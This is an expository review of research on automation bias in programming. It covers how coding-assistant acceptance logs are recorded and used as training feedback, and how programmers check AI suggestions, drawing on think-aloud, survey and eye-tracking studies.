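# Automation Bias and Unreviewed Acceptance of Coding Assistant Suggestions

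## What an accepted suggestion records

A coding assistant is a program that proposes code to a programmer, who decides whether to take it. Current assistants run on large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and source code. A suggestion is the code an assistant proposes, whether half a line or a change across a dozen files. An acceptance is the act of taking a suggestion, usually with a key press or a click, which the software logs. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. GitHub, which sells the widely used assistant Copilot, includes this rate in its dashboards for business customers. Some developers of assistants also train their models on acceptances. What the programmer did before accepting matters for that training, but the log contains very little about it.

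*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes programmers who work with an assistant as shifting effort from producing solutions to evaluating them. In the study's hour-long sessions with 14 student and professional developers, 808 of 2,013 actions involved a language model.

### Three forms of assistance

The simplest form is inline completion. When the programmer pauses, the assistant suggests code in dimmed text at the cursor, either to finish the line or to add a whole block. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a manual page for its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), lists the controls: Tab accepts the text, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line. Copilot also offers "next edit suggestions", which propose a change elsewhere in the file. For these, the first Tab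 moves the cursor to the proposed edit and the second accepts it.

In a chat panel, the programmer describes a task in words and the assistant answers with blocks of code. GitHub counts four actions there as acceptances: applying a block to a file, inserting it at the cursor, inserting it into the terminal, and clicking the Copy button. It does not count selecting the block and pressing Ctrl+C. The count can therefore include code that a programmer copied only to paste into a message to a colleague, and miss code copied by keyboard straight into the project. Edit panels work on several files at once. Visual Studio has accept controls for a single changed passage, for a file, and for all files together, so one click can accept a very large amount of code.

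An agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, editing files and running commands as it goes. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that VS Code saves edits by Copilot's agent to disk while they still await review. Any tests the programmer runs in the meantime therefore use the changed files. Clicking Keep clears the "pending" mark, and clicking Undo reverts the edit. Staging a change (marking it for inclusion in the next saved version of the project) automatically counts as Keep. An older mode, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, has an optional setting that keeps all pending edits after a delay, even if the programmer does nothing. Changes that the agent makes through terminal commands never appear in the list of pending edits. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex have no Keep button in the same editor. The programmer compares the old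 and new versions of the files, and the edits stand unless somebody reverts them.

According to GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and the sample record on that page shows an agent adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947 with an acceptance count of zero. Anyone measuring acceptance for agents therefore has to pick a substitute, such as a click on Keep or the merging of the finished change into the shared codebase. VS Code has one control that comes closer to recording a check, a "Mark as Reviewed" button in its window for managing agents. The button resets if the file changes again, but it records only the programmer's claim to have reviewed the file.

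### One entry in the log

Inline completion has the clearest record. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, give its format for Copilot as of August 2022. Each event produces a tuple (*t*, *A*, *P*, *S*): the time since the session began, the action, features of the prompt (the portion of existing code that Copilot sent to the model) and features of the suggestion. The action is one of "shown", "accepted", "rejected" and "browse", the last for paging through alternatives. With invented values, the record of one acceptance might look like this:

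| Time *t* | Action *A* | Prompt features *P* | Suggestion features *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410.9 s | shown | Python, 1,840 characters | 2 lines, 69 characters |
| 412.6 s | accepted | Python, 1,840 characters | 2 lines, 69 characters |

If the tool's developer also stores the text of the prompt and the suggestion, the record has the form of a training example, with an input, an output and what looks like a judgment of the output. The two times show that the suggestion was on screen for 1.7 seconds, but the record doesn't show whether the programmer read the two lines in that time, read them a minute later, or ran them. Mozannar and colleagues make the same point about their telemetry, which captures instantaneous actions but not the activities between them, such as double-checking.

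Rejections are even harder to interpret. Pressing Escape logs one, but so does typing anything that differs from the suggestion, so a fast typist can "reject" grey text without noticing it. GitHub now describes typing on as ignoring a suggestion, as distinct from dismissing it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) partly addresses the problem by separately counting rejections made within 0.3 seconds, which its pilot tests indicated were blind dismissals. Its acceptance rate, however, counts all acceptances the same way, no matter how fast they were.

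Programmers can also accept a suggestion without pressing Tab, by typing it out themselves. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students in a first-year programming course a completion tool named Clover, and 34 of them typed out a suggestion character by character at least once. Clover records this as a "slow accept". A log of Tab presses alone would not capture it, although a student who retypes a line has probably read more of it than one who presses Tab.

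### Why developers of models want this log

Implicit feedback is evidence of a preference inferred from behaviour rather than from a rating. A video service uses it when it treats watching to the end as a sign that the viewer liked the video, and a company uses it when it treats pressing Tab to accept a suggestion as a sign that the code is good. In coding assistants, this practice dates back to Copilot's technical preview in 2021. Under the preview's terms, *Additional telemetry*, GitHub collected "suggestions accepted or dismissed" and shared this usage information with OpenAI to develop and improve the product.

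To get explicit judgements, a company has to pay programmers to read code and compare versions of it, and reading unfamiliar code is slow. Recording acceptances costs nothing beyond the storage. Acceptances are also plentiful, since in the 2022 Copilot sessions a suggestion appeared about every fifteen seconds on average. They come from people working on their own projects, with private code and half-finished designs that no set of test problems reproduces. Unlike paid raters, these programmers have a stake in the code working.

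Programmers press Tab to get on with the task, not to grade the model, and whether they press it depends on their habits and the timing of the suggestion as well as the quality of the code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses typing speed, file navigation and editing activity to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and holds back the request when acceptance is unlikely. Over four months of ordinary use, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The filter never inspected the code or the prompt, so the increase presumably came from better timing rather than a better model. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) similarly reports that accepted suggestions came from developers with higher past acceptance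 rates and followed longer gaps since the previous suggestion.

### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

In the 1990s, long before coding assistants, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied in aviation what they named automation bias, in which people use an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. This leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not report it.

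*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked through a simulated flight task with gauges to watch and points on a map to report. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed every error.

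The students in the experiment underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but followed it anyway. A programmer's stated distrust of an assistant is therefore weak evidence that he or she checks its output. The group with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the group without it. Relying on a mostly correct system can improve average performance while producing errors that the same person would hardly ever make alone.

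A trap that Hutchison and colleagues built into Clover can lead to an error of commission in programming. A student writing a counter needs `count++`, which adds one, but the tool suggests `count--`, which subtracts one. A student who presses Tab accepts the suggestion even though the surrounding code shows that it is wrong. An error of omission would occur if a programmer asked an assistant to look for security problems in a file, the assistant reported none, and the programmer overlooked a plain-text password that they would have caught by reading the file unaided.

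Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. For example, a programmer who has seen an agent make forty good edits and has a meeting in five minutes might scroll past the forty-first too quickly to notice a mistake. The programmer is complacent even if that edit is correct, because complacency describes how closely the person monitored.

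Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. When automation fails to announce an event and the operator misses it, Skitka attributes the miss to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. The disagreement matters little for acceptance logs, because an acceptance requires a suggestion, so any error logged as an approval is an error of commission.

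Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* defines overreliance broadly, as the misuse of automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. For code, it is more useful to define overreliance narrowly, as accepting output that is wrong. This definition depends on the outcome, which separates overreliance from the other two terms. A programmer who studies a sorting function for ten minutes, misses a subtle fault and accepts it has overrelied without being complacent. A programmer who accepts a function without reading it has skipped the check, but has not overrelied if the function happens to be correct.

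### Four meanings of one key press

A logged acceptance can mean that the programmer read the suggestion, compared it with what the task required and judged it correct. Anyone who uses the log as a record of correct code assumes that acceptances mean this.

Accepting a suggestion can also mean deferring the check. Sometimes the programmer has to. Mozannar and colleagues show Copilot writing a class for logistic regression (a standard statistical model) one line at a time, including a line that calls a method named `cost` that does not exist yet. The programmer can't tell whether that line is right until Copilot has also proposed the method, so they accept it and wait. Others accept because the editor colours accepted code, which makes it easier to read than grey text. In either case, the log records the acceptance before the check begins, and the entry stays the same if the programmer later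 finds a fault or never checks.

A third meaning is that the suggestion is easier to fix than to type. The programmer sees that it is wrong but takes it because most of the characters are usable. Such an acceptance is close to the opposite of an endorsement, and it may be common. In the Clover study, students pressed Tab and left the suggestion alone 17.1 times on average, and pressed Tab and immediately edited it 17.7 times. Students varied widely (both standard deviations were about 30), and some of the edits were surely repairs of faults noticed only after accepting. Still, a log that recorded only the Tab press would not have distinguished the edited suggestions from those left alone.

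Finally, an acceptance can mean that the programmer did not check whether the code was right. Such an unexamined acceptance records no judgement of the code. The programmer may have been in a hurry, or may have stopped reading suggestions of that kind because earlier ones were good.

All four leave the same entry, so a developer who trains a model on accepted suggestions is using some mixture of them. How often does each occur, and what does a model learn when many of the approvals come from people who had not yet checked the code, or never did?

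## How programmers check a suggestion and how long it takes

Acceptance logs don't record what programmers do between logged events, and only the programmers can report it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore asked them in a 2022 study. They recruited 21 software engineers, researchers and graduate interns from their own organisation and gave each a programming task meant to fit into 20 minutes, using the August 2022 version of Copilot. The tasks included finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, training and comparing statistical models, and writing tests for a function. Nineteen participants worked in Python, and eleven had never used Copilot before.

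Right after coding, each participant watched a recording of their own screen, which the researchers had split into segments at every logged event, such as a suggestion appearing or the participant accepting it. They labelled each segment with one of twelve activity states. An observer could have guessed some of these, such as "writing new functionality" or "debugging/testing code", but only the participant could identify others, such as "thinking/verifying suggestion" or "deferring thought for later". The latter meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so later. Participants labelled 3,137 segments. They marked another 353 "I don't know", mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers excluded those.

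Programmers labeled the segments from memory, though only minutes later, and gave each segment a single label even if they had done several things in it. The instructions also gave priority to typing, so someone who looked over a suggestion and then wrote their own code in the same segment was supposed to label it "writing new functionality". The totals therefore probably understate the time people spent checking.

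### Time spent and suggestions accepted

Sessions lasted 12.2 minutes on average. Copilot showed 1,024 suggestions across all sessions, and participants accepted 34.0% of them, though individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. Verifying suggestions took more time than any other activity, at 22.4% of the average session, compared with 14.1% for writing new code. In a session of average length, participants would spend about 2 minutes and 45 seconds on verification, or roughly three and a half seconds per suggestion shown.

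Participants also spent time waiting for suggestions, writing comments to prompt them, editing the ones they had accepted, and deferring thought about them until later. Together with verification, these activities took up 51.5% of the average session. The share varied widely (the standard deviation was 19.3 percentage points) but was above 21% for every participant. Because the study had no group working without Copilot, we can't determine from it whether the suggestions saved more time than these activities took.

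Whether participants accepted a suggestion depended heavily on what they were doing when it appeared:

| Activity while the suggestion was on screen | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Deferring thought for later | 0.98 |
| Thinking about or verifying the suggestion | 0.80 |
| Debugging or testing code | 0.23 |
| Thinking about new code to write | 0.12 |
| Writing a prompt | 0.11 |
| Writing new functionality | 0.07 |
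| Editing the last suggestion | 0.03 |

The table above gives 0.80 for verifying, but the paper's main text gives 0.70. The lower figure matches a separate measure in the appendix, the probability that a participant accepts a suggestion within the next two logged events. The table uses the more direct measure, the share of suggestions on screen during the activity that were accepted.

The 0.98 for deferring is almost no evidence of how participants behaved, because the state's definition already includes accepting the suggestion. If anything, it is odd that the figure is not 1. The 0.80 for verifying is more informative, but the rule about typing may have inflated it. If a participant read a suggestion, disliked it and typed something else, that considered rejection could have been counted under "writing new functionality" instead of verifying.

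Programmers may reject a suggestion for reasons other than bad code, which could explain some of the low acceptance rates further down the table. While participants were writing prompts, Copilot showed them 234 suggestions, and they accepted 10.7%. The roughly 209 they didn't accept make up nearly a third of the 676 or so that participants passed over in the whole study. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that people simply wanted to finish writing the prompt in their own words. If so, a model trained to treat those 209 suggestions as bad code would be learning mostly from cases where Copilot interrupted someone who was still writing.

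### Accepting first and checking afterwards

Participants labelled 61 segments as deferrals. In 53.2% of cases they went on to verify the suggestion immediately afterwards.

Measuring checking by how long a suggestion stayed on screen misses any checking done after the programmer accepts it. For deferred suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues found a mean verification time of 3.25 seconds before the key press and a median of 1.99 seconds. When they included later checking, the mean rose to 15.21 seconds and the median to 6.48. The mean is much higher than the median because some checks were very long. Based on the means, almost four-fifths of the checking time came after the log had recorded the acceptance.

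Participants who verified a suggestion before accepting it returned afterward to verify it again 19% of the time. Counting these later checks raised the mean verification time from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. So a programmer may have checked a suggestion fairly carefully even if it was on screen only briefly.

Participants were also more likely to edit an accepted suggestion later if they had deferred checking it (probability 0.53) than if they had verified it first (0.18). Deferred and verified suggestions were about the same length (76 and 69 characters on average, a difference well within chance), although the researchers had guessed that people defer checking long suggestions because they are tedious to read on the spot.

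The gap in editing has at least two possible explanations. Programmers who check suggestions before accepting them can reject the faulty ones, while those who defer checking have to fix the faults later. Or programmers may defer checking when a suggestion already looks incomplete, and would have edited it anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, accepting a suggestion before checking it is a weaker endorsement of the code as written. Partly for this reason, the researchers recommend counting accepted suggestions that are still in the code some time later, for example after ten minutes.

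Participants deferred the check on roughly 17.5% of the suggestions they accepted, if each of the 61 labelled deferrals corresponds to one acceptance. The paper doesn't give this share, but participants accepted 34.0% of 1,024 suggestions, or about 348, and 61 is about 17.5% of that.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Each deferral label covers exactly one accepted suggestion. The 0.98 in the table suggests that this is nearly right.
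- The "I don't know" segments, which made up 6.5% of session time, don't hide many further deferrals.
- Participants recognised a deferral when they saw one in the recording, and were willing to label it as such.
- The total of 1,024 suggestions is correct. The paper's introduction gives 1,096, which would bring the share down to about 16%.

Only the third of these could substantially change the conclusions. The twelve states include no label for accepting a suggestion with no intention of checking it. The nearest is "not thinking", which also covers being away from the keyboard. A participant who pressed Tab out of habit and later labelled the recording for a research study might well have chosen "deferring thought for later" as the closest fit, or "verifying" because they had at least glanced at the text.

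If 53.2% of the 61 deferrals led straight to verification, about 29 did not, or some 8% of all acceptances. Some participants presumably accepted a few more lines and then checked the whole block, so 8% is too high as an estimate of deferred checks that people forgot or dropped. But the figure also excludes suggestions that participants accepted without ever meaning to check them. The study therefore shows that deferral is an ordinary part of working with inline completion, but it does not establish how often programmers accept suggestions without examining them.

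All these findings come from 21 people who each worked for about twelve minutes on small assigned tasks. They had no colleagues waiting and would never have to maintain the code. These conditions could bias the results in either direction, because people may check more carefully when a researcher is recording them, or less carefully when nothing depends on the outcome.

### Matching at a glance and checking with care

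Mozannar's label "verifying" covers anything from a glance to a line-by-line reading. In a more detailed study, *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 from academia and five from industry, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The tasks were in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java, and some required adding to an existing program. The researchers began without a hypothesis. They tagged the recordings, grouped the tags, and designed new tasks to test the patterns they thought they saw, until additional participants showed them nothing new.

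The main pattern was that participants worked in two modes. In acceleration mode, the programmer knows what to write next and uses Copilot to type it faster. In exploration mode, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach. Participants switched between modes within a single task and checked suggestions very differently in each.

In acceleration mode, participants checked suggestions by matching patterns. They looked for a function name they expected or the right control structure (the arrangement of loops and branches that determines the order in which code runs). One participant wanted a recursive solution, in which a function calls itself, and rejected a suggestion as soon as they saw a loop. Another said they pictured the shape of the code and trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to that picture. Participants tended to reject long suggestions in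 this mode, and one dismissed 16 lines after four seconds.

A programmer who already has a line in mind can check a suggestion quickly without being careless, because they only need to compare the two. But this check will miss a mistake in the line they had in mind, and it is also likely to miss a wrong detail in a suggestion that otherwise looks familiar. For example, the suggestion of `count--` in place of `count++`, described in the previous section, has the same shape as the line a student writing a counter would be looking for.

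Some participants accepted a suggestion and checked the names in it seconds later. One accepted a call to a function named `handshake()`, found that the function didn't exist, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing track of the task. Another had made a habit of checking names after accepting them, and said that one suggested name was so similar to a real one that "I could have been fooled".

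In exploration mode, participants checked more slowly and with more methods. Barke and colleagues describe four:

- **Examination**, or reading the code closely, sometimes line by line.
- **Execution**, or running it. One participant tested a function that pairs up neighbouring letters by feeding it the word "helloworld". Another wrote small tests for a suggested function that computes Fibonacci numbers.
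- **Static analysis**, in which a tool inspects code without running it, for example to catch a piece of text passed to a function that needs a number. In Rust this happens continuously in the background.
- **Documentation**, or looking up what an unfamiliar function does and what inputs it takes.

How programmers checked a suggestion depended on the language and the task as well as the mode. One participant working in Rust never ran the code, even though the task was designed to encourage testing and came with a test case. The participant relied on the background analyser and said that it would have been different in Python. A type checker catches a large class of errors, but it has no access to the task description, so a program can pass it and still compute the wrong thing.

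Participants interacted with Copilot for 248.6 minutes in exploration mode and 104.7 minutes in acceleration mode. Programmers who had professional experience in the language or had used Copilot before spent more of their time in acceleration mode. Running code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration mode than in exploration mode. The researchers explain that code in exploration mode is often too incomplete to run, and that careful reading took so much time there that it left little for other checks. They couldn't measure the time participants spent on static analysis because it runs automatically.

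In exploration mode, programmers could view up to ten alternative Copilot suggestions in a side panel, and some participants took repetition among them as a sign of reliability. One participant, who had never used a particular networking library, saw that several suggestions called the same method and accepted the first. Such agreement carries some information, because a model's suggestions tend to vary when they are guesses. But the alternatives are not independent, because they all come from one model. If that model has learned an outdated way of using the library, all ten may contain the same mistake.

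In this mode, programmers also accepted large blocks of code as starting points to edit. One accepted 40 lines because they were "close enough to what I want that I can modify it", and another kept the branching structure of a 15-line suggestion but deleted the code inside the branches. A log would record both as acceptances of the full suggestion.

Running the code could expose a fault without leading to a fix. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, and the program failed when it tried to write to the file. Running it revealed the failure right away, but the participant couldn't find the cause, spent a long time adding unrelated code, and didn't finish the task. Other participants said they found it harder to debug code they hadn't written.

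The sample is small and mostly academic, and the researchers both devised the categories and applied them. However, they then looked at five programmers who had livestreamed themselves using Copilot, and found the same two modes and the same ways of checking.

### Running code more than reading it

Models have improved a lot since 2022, and many programmers now ask for whole functions or programs instead of line completions. Comparing a suggestion with a line they already have in mind is of little use for checking that much code. Studies published in 2026 suggest that programmers now check suggestions mainly by running the code.

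For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues adapted Mozannar's labelling tool and used it with 76 developers, most recruited from university software engineering courses. Participants had 25 minutes to automate tasks on GitHub in Python or to build and query a database in Java. Sixty-two could use any assistant, and most chose ChatGPT. The other 14 worked without one. Afterwards, all participants divided their recordings into intervals and labelled each with an intention, an action, a tool and an emotion.

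Compared with participants who had no assistant, the AI group's share of intervals spent executing code was 9.6 percentage points higher, and its share spent on reading and comprehension was 14.6 points lower. Participants often pasted in generated code, ran it, and moved on if it worked, without trying to understand it. The intention to evaluate suggestions was also 6.9 points more common in the AI group, but this is nearly inevitable because the other participants had no assistant suggestions to evaluate.

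Part of the drop in reading may be documentation that people no longer needed to read, because "reading and comprehension" covers web pages and instructions as well as code, and the AI group used search engines far less. The two groups may also have differed in their habits from the start, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. They put people who rarely or never used AI for programming into the group without it.

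The results of the tasks give some idea of what running the code failed to catch. Of the 62 participants with AI, 32 completed every part of their task, but only 10 got every part right. The other 22 had finished with at least one part wrong. Some may have known and run out of time. Still, the researchers had picked tasks with visible results, such as a new repository or an updated database, so that participants could see whether their code worked. (Nobody in the group without AI completed every part, so none of this suggests that they would have done better alone.)

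Among scientists, running the code is the most common check by a wide margin. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed free-text answers from a survey of July and August 2025, in which researchers described one recent programming task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, with a median of six years' programming experience. In the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify, the researchers reported these checks, often more than one at a time:

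| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Review by a colleague | 2.0% |

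The true rates are probably higher, because respondents mentioned only the checks they thought worth mentioning. Someone who writes "I ran it" may well have read the code first. The classification was also strict. An account that mentioned inspecting a plot didn't count as running the code, even though the code has to run to produce a plot, and "I tested it" counted as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant automated tests. On the other hand, respondents had a reason to exaggerate their diligence. The ranking of the checks is more trustworthy than the percentages.

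The checks varied with the task, mostly in sensible ways. For plots, 56 of 100 accounts mentioned looking at the result, which is enough when the request was to thicken a line or change a colour. Debugging is more worrying, because in 31 of 88 accounts the only check was to run the code, typically to see whether the error message had gone. The message can disappear because the fault is fixed or because the new code hides it, and a run without errors looks the same in both cases. People doing mathematical or scientific computing were more thorough. Only 7 of 59 relied on running the code alone, and others compared the output with published results or worked out a few values by hand.

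O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting checks by whether they bring in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the assistant. Such evidence comes from a hand calculation, an older program that does the same job or a colleague's opinion, but not from running the code, looking at the output or asking the same assistant for an explanation. This distinction seems more useful than the usual one between formal and informal testing, particularly for scientists, who often write code because they don't know what the answer should be. By this standard, most of the common checks in the table are weak.

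Experience made little difference to how programmers checked suggestions. Veterans reported about as many kinds of check as beginners, and mostly the same ones. But some respondents said that close scrutiny was the first thing they dropped under time pressure. One said that the longer and more complicated a piece of work became, "the less I read it". Another usually deferred reviewing a whole program until after seeing that it worked, and concluded that this meant "frequently running untested code".

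### Changes over six months

If assistants write more of the code, checking should make up a growing part of a programmer's work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) is one of the few studies to survey the same people about this twice. Vella and Blincoe sent questionnaires to professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 answered both. The engineers rated how using an assistant changed the time they spent on each of six activities, from 1 (much less) through 3 (no change) to 5 (much more).

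No single activity changed significantly between the two dates, but the balance between creating and verifying code did. Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) into a creation score, and those for reviewing, testing and debugging into a verification score. Among the 88 engineers with complete answers, the verification score's lead widened from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a moderate effect that is unlikely to be due to chance.

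On average, these engineers still reported spending less time on verification and testing with an assistant than without one, although both scores rose. Verification went from 2.77 to 2.92, slightly below the midpoint of "about the same", and testing went from 2.52 to 2.77. Only reviewing code ended above the midpoint, at 3.16. Most of the imbalance between writing and checking comes from the time they no longer spent writing. In the full April 2025 sample of 101 engineers, 82% reported spending less time on writing code.

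The share of work that goes to verification appears to have grown, while the hours engineers reported spending on it have hardly changed. If they accepted more code in those hours, each line got less attention, but the questionnaires didn't ask how much code they accepted. The questionnaires also didn't define "reviewing", which could include reading code that colleagues had produced with their own assistants.

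## What eye tracking shows about attention to AI-written code

Most of the evidence in the previous section came from programmers describing their own checking. An eye tracker instead records where they look, using a camera that is often a thin bar below the screen. In the studies below, it estimates where they are looking between 60 and 1,000 times a second. Software matches each estimate to the code displayed there, sometimes down to a single token, such as a name, a number or a bracket.

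### Fixations and saccades

When people read code, their eyes pause on one spot, usually for at least 200 milliseconds, then jump quickly to the next. The pauses are called fixations, and people take in most of what they read during them. The jumps are called saccades. Researchers count the fixations on a piece of code, add up how long they last, and measure the length of the saccades in pixels.

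Eye tracking is better evidence that a programmer neglected a line of code than that they scrutinized it. If their eyes never stopped on the line, they almost certainly didn't read it closely, but a ten-second look could mean they were working through its logic or were confused by it.

Saccades are harder to interpret because short ones could indicate either careful reading or disorganised searching. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) treats short saccades as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong et al., 2020) predicted that programmers who distrusted code would make shorter saccades because their search would be more random and less efficient.

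The way an editor displays code also affects these measures. In *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026), 53 programmers read three short Java programs. One appeared all at once, one character by character, and one in chunks that followed the program's structure. Programmers made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually. Su and colleagues warn that one gaze pattern can reflect different mental processes depending on the task, so the lower count doesn't show that the programmers had become careless.

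### Copilot compared with a human partner

The best-known gaze result on coding assistants comes from *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), in which 21 computer science students built a text version of the game Minesweeper in Python. Each student worked with Copilot for 20 minutes and pair programmed with another person for 20 minutes, spending ten minutes as the "driver", who types, and ten as the "navigator", who watches for mistakes and thinks ahead. The order of the three conditions was random. Al Madi dropped some recordings because of tracking errors, which left gaze data from 15 students.

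| Average per token | With Copilot | As driver | As navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total fixation time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Length of first fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

Al Madi concludes that programmers direct less visual attention to Copilot's code and suggests this might indicate automation bias. He also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection, but didn't count how often.

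The difference is modest. Students made 10% to 12% fewer fixations per token with Copilot and spent 12% to 16% less time on each token. For a line of ten tokens, that is about 21 fixations instead of 23 or 24, and 5.9 seconds instead of 6.6 to 7.0. They spent less time mostly because they looked back at the code less often; each fixation was nearly as long. On average, students were still reading, but these figures cover everything on screen, so they could have read some suggestions closely and ignored others.

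The difference is also less certain than the p-values (below 0.001 for all three rows) suggest. A study of only 15 students would be unlikely to distinguish an 11-millisecond gap in the first fixation so clearly from chance. The tests probably treated each token as a separate observation, although tokens read by the same person are not independent.

Even if the difference is real, there are explanations for it other than automation bias:

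- Students produced more code with Copilot. Adjusted for the length of the sessions, they wrote 19 lines on average, compared with 11 as driver and 15 as navigator. Anyone who spreads the same amount of looking over more code will look less at each token.
- Two people working together talk about the code, which gives them reasons to look at it again.
- The comparison covers whole sessions, so the Copilot figures presumably include code that students typed themselves.
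- Ignoring a suggestion can be the right decision. In Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, 21 beginners wrote a short program with Copilot and ChatGPT while an eye tracker recorded them. The stronger students were able to ignore unhelpful suggestions, while others struggled.

One result does favour Al Madi's interpretation. Code from the Copilot sessions scored higher on a standard measure of how hard code is to understand, and harder code should have attracted more attention. Students looked at it somewhat less, but the reason remains unclear. The study can't establish automation bias because Al Madi didn't test whether students missed errors they would otherwise have caught.

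### The same code with and without an AI label

Khojah and colleagues compared how people read the same code with and without an AI label. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code came from versions of two open-source projects that predated Copilot and ChatGPT, and the researchers had added some faults. They falsely labelled certain passages as the work of an invented assistant, CodeForgeAI. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage, so any difference in how people read it should come from the label.

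Participants' fixation time on a passage was roughly 39% longer when it had the label, with a 95% credible interval of 9% to 75% (0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.56). The label added about 5 seconds, or 33%, for a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds. It added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines, but this is the largest of several uncertain estimates rather than the typical effect. The label made no meaningful difference for very short passages.

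Saccade length barely changed (estimate 0.01, interval -0.07 to 0.10). The interval rules out a change much larger than 10% in either direction. Participants' eyes typically moved about 100 pixels at a time, so a 10% change is roughly half the width of a word.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends entirely on treating saccade length as a measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads every line twice makes eye jumps of the same length as one who reads each line once, but has surely been more thorough. Counting the faults participants found would have helped settle the question, but the researchers chose not to score this and told participants so.

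It's also unclear how much of the extra time came from believing that an AI had written the code. The label highlighted the passage, which could draw attention whatever the label said. It also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and went back and forth to check the code against it, while others read it first as documentation. Participants who saw the passage without a label had no prompt to use, so some of the extra time may have come from having more information rather than from trusting the code less.

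Participants' accounts of their reviewing often didn't match what they did. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same approach to all the code, but even they tended to briefly check the prompt or the labelled passage for obvious problems. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, reported paying little attention to the labelled passages unless there was time to spare, but the gaze recording showed the manager spending more time on them. Others said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The saccades didn't confirm this, but they may have been right for the reason above.

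### Looking longer and finding more faults

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured whether participants fixed faults in code written by Copilot. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair the faulty code in three Java projects, and told a random half that Copilot had written it. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised.

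Participants who knew the source fixed 57.7% of the faults, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.042). Their fixations on each project totaled 254 seconds on average, 23% more than the others' 207 (p = 0.050), and they reported more effort. They also seemed to trace code through the project more often, but that difference (p = 0.078) was one of several with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, which the researchers call "partially significant". With so many comparisons and only 14 people in each group, a few such results would be expected by chance. The higher repair rate is the most important finding, but it needs a larger replication. It was fairly consistent, with the informed group doing better on eight of the twelve faults and worse on one.

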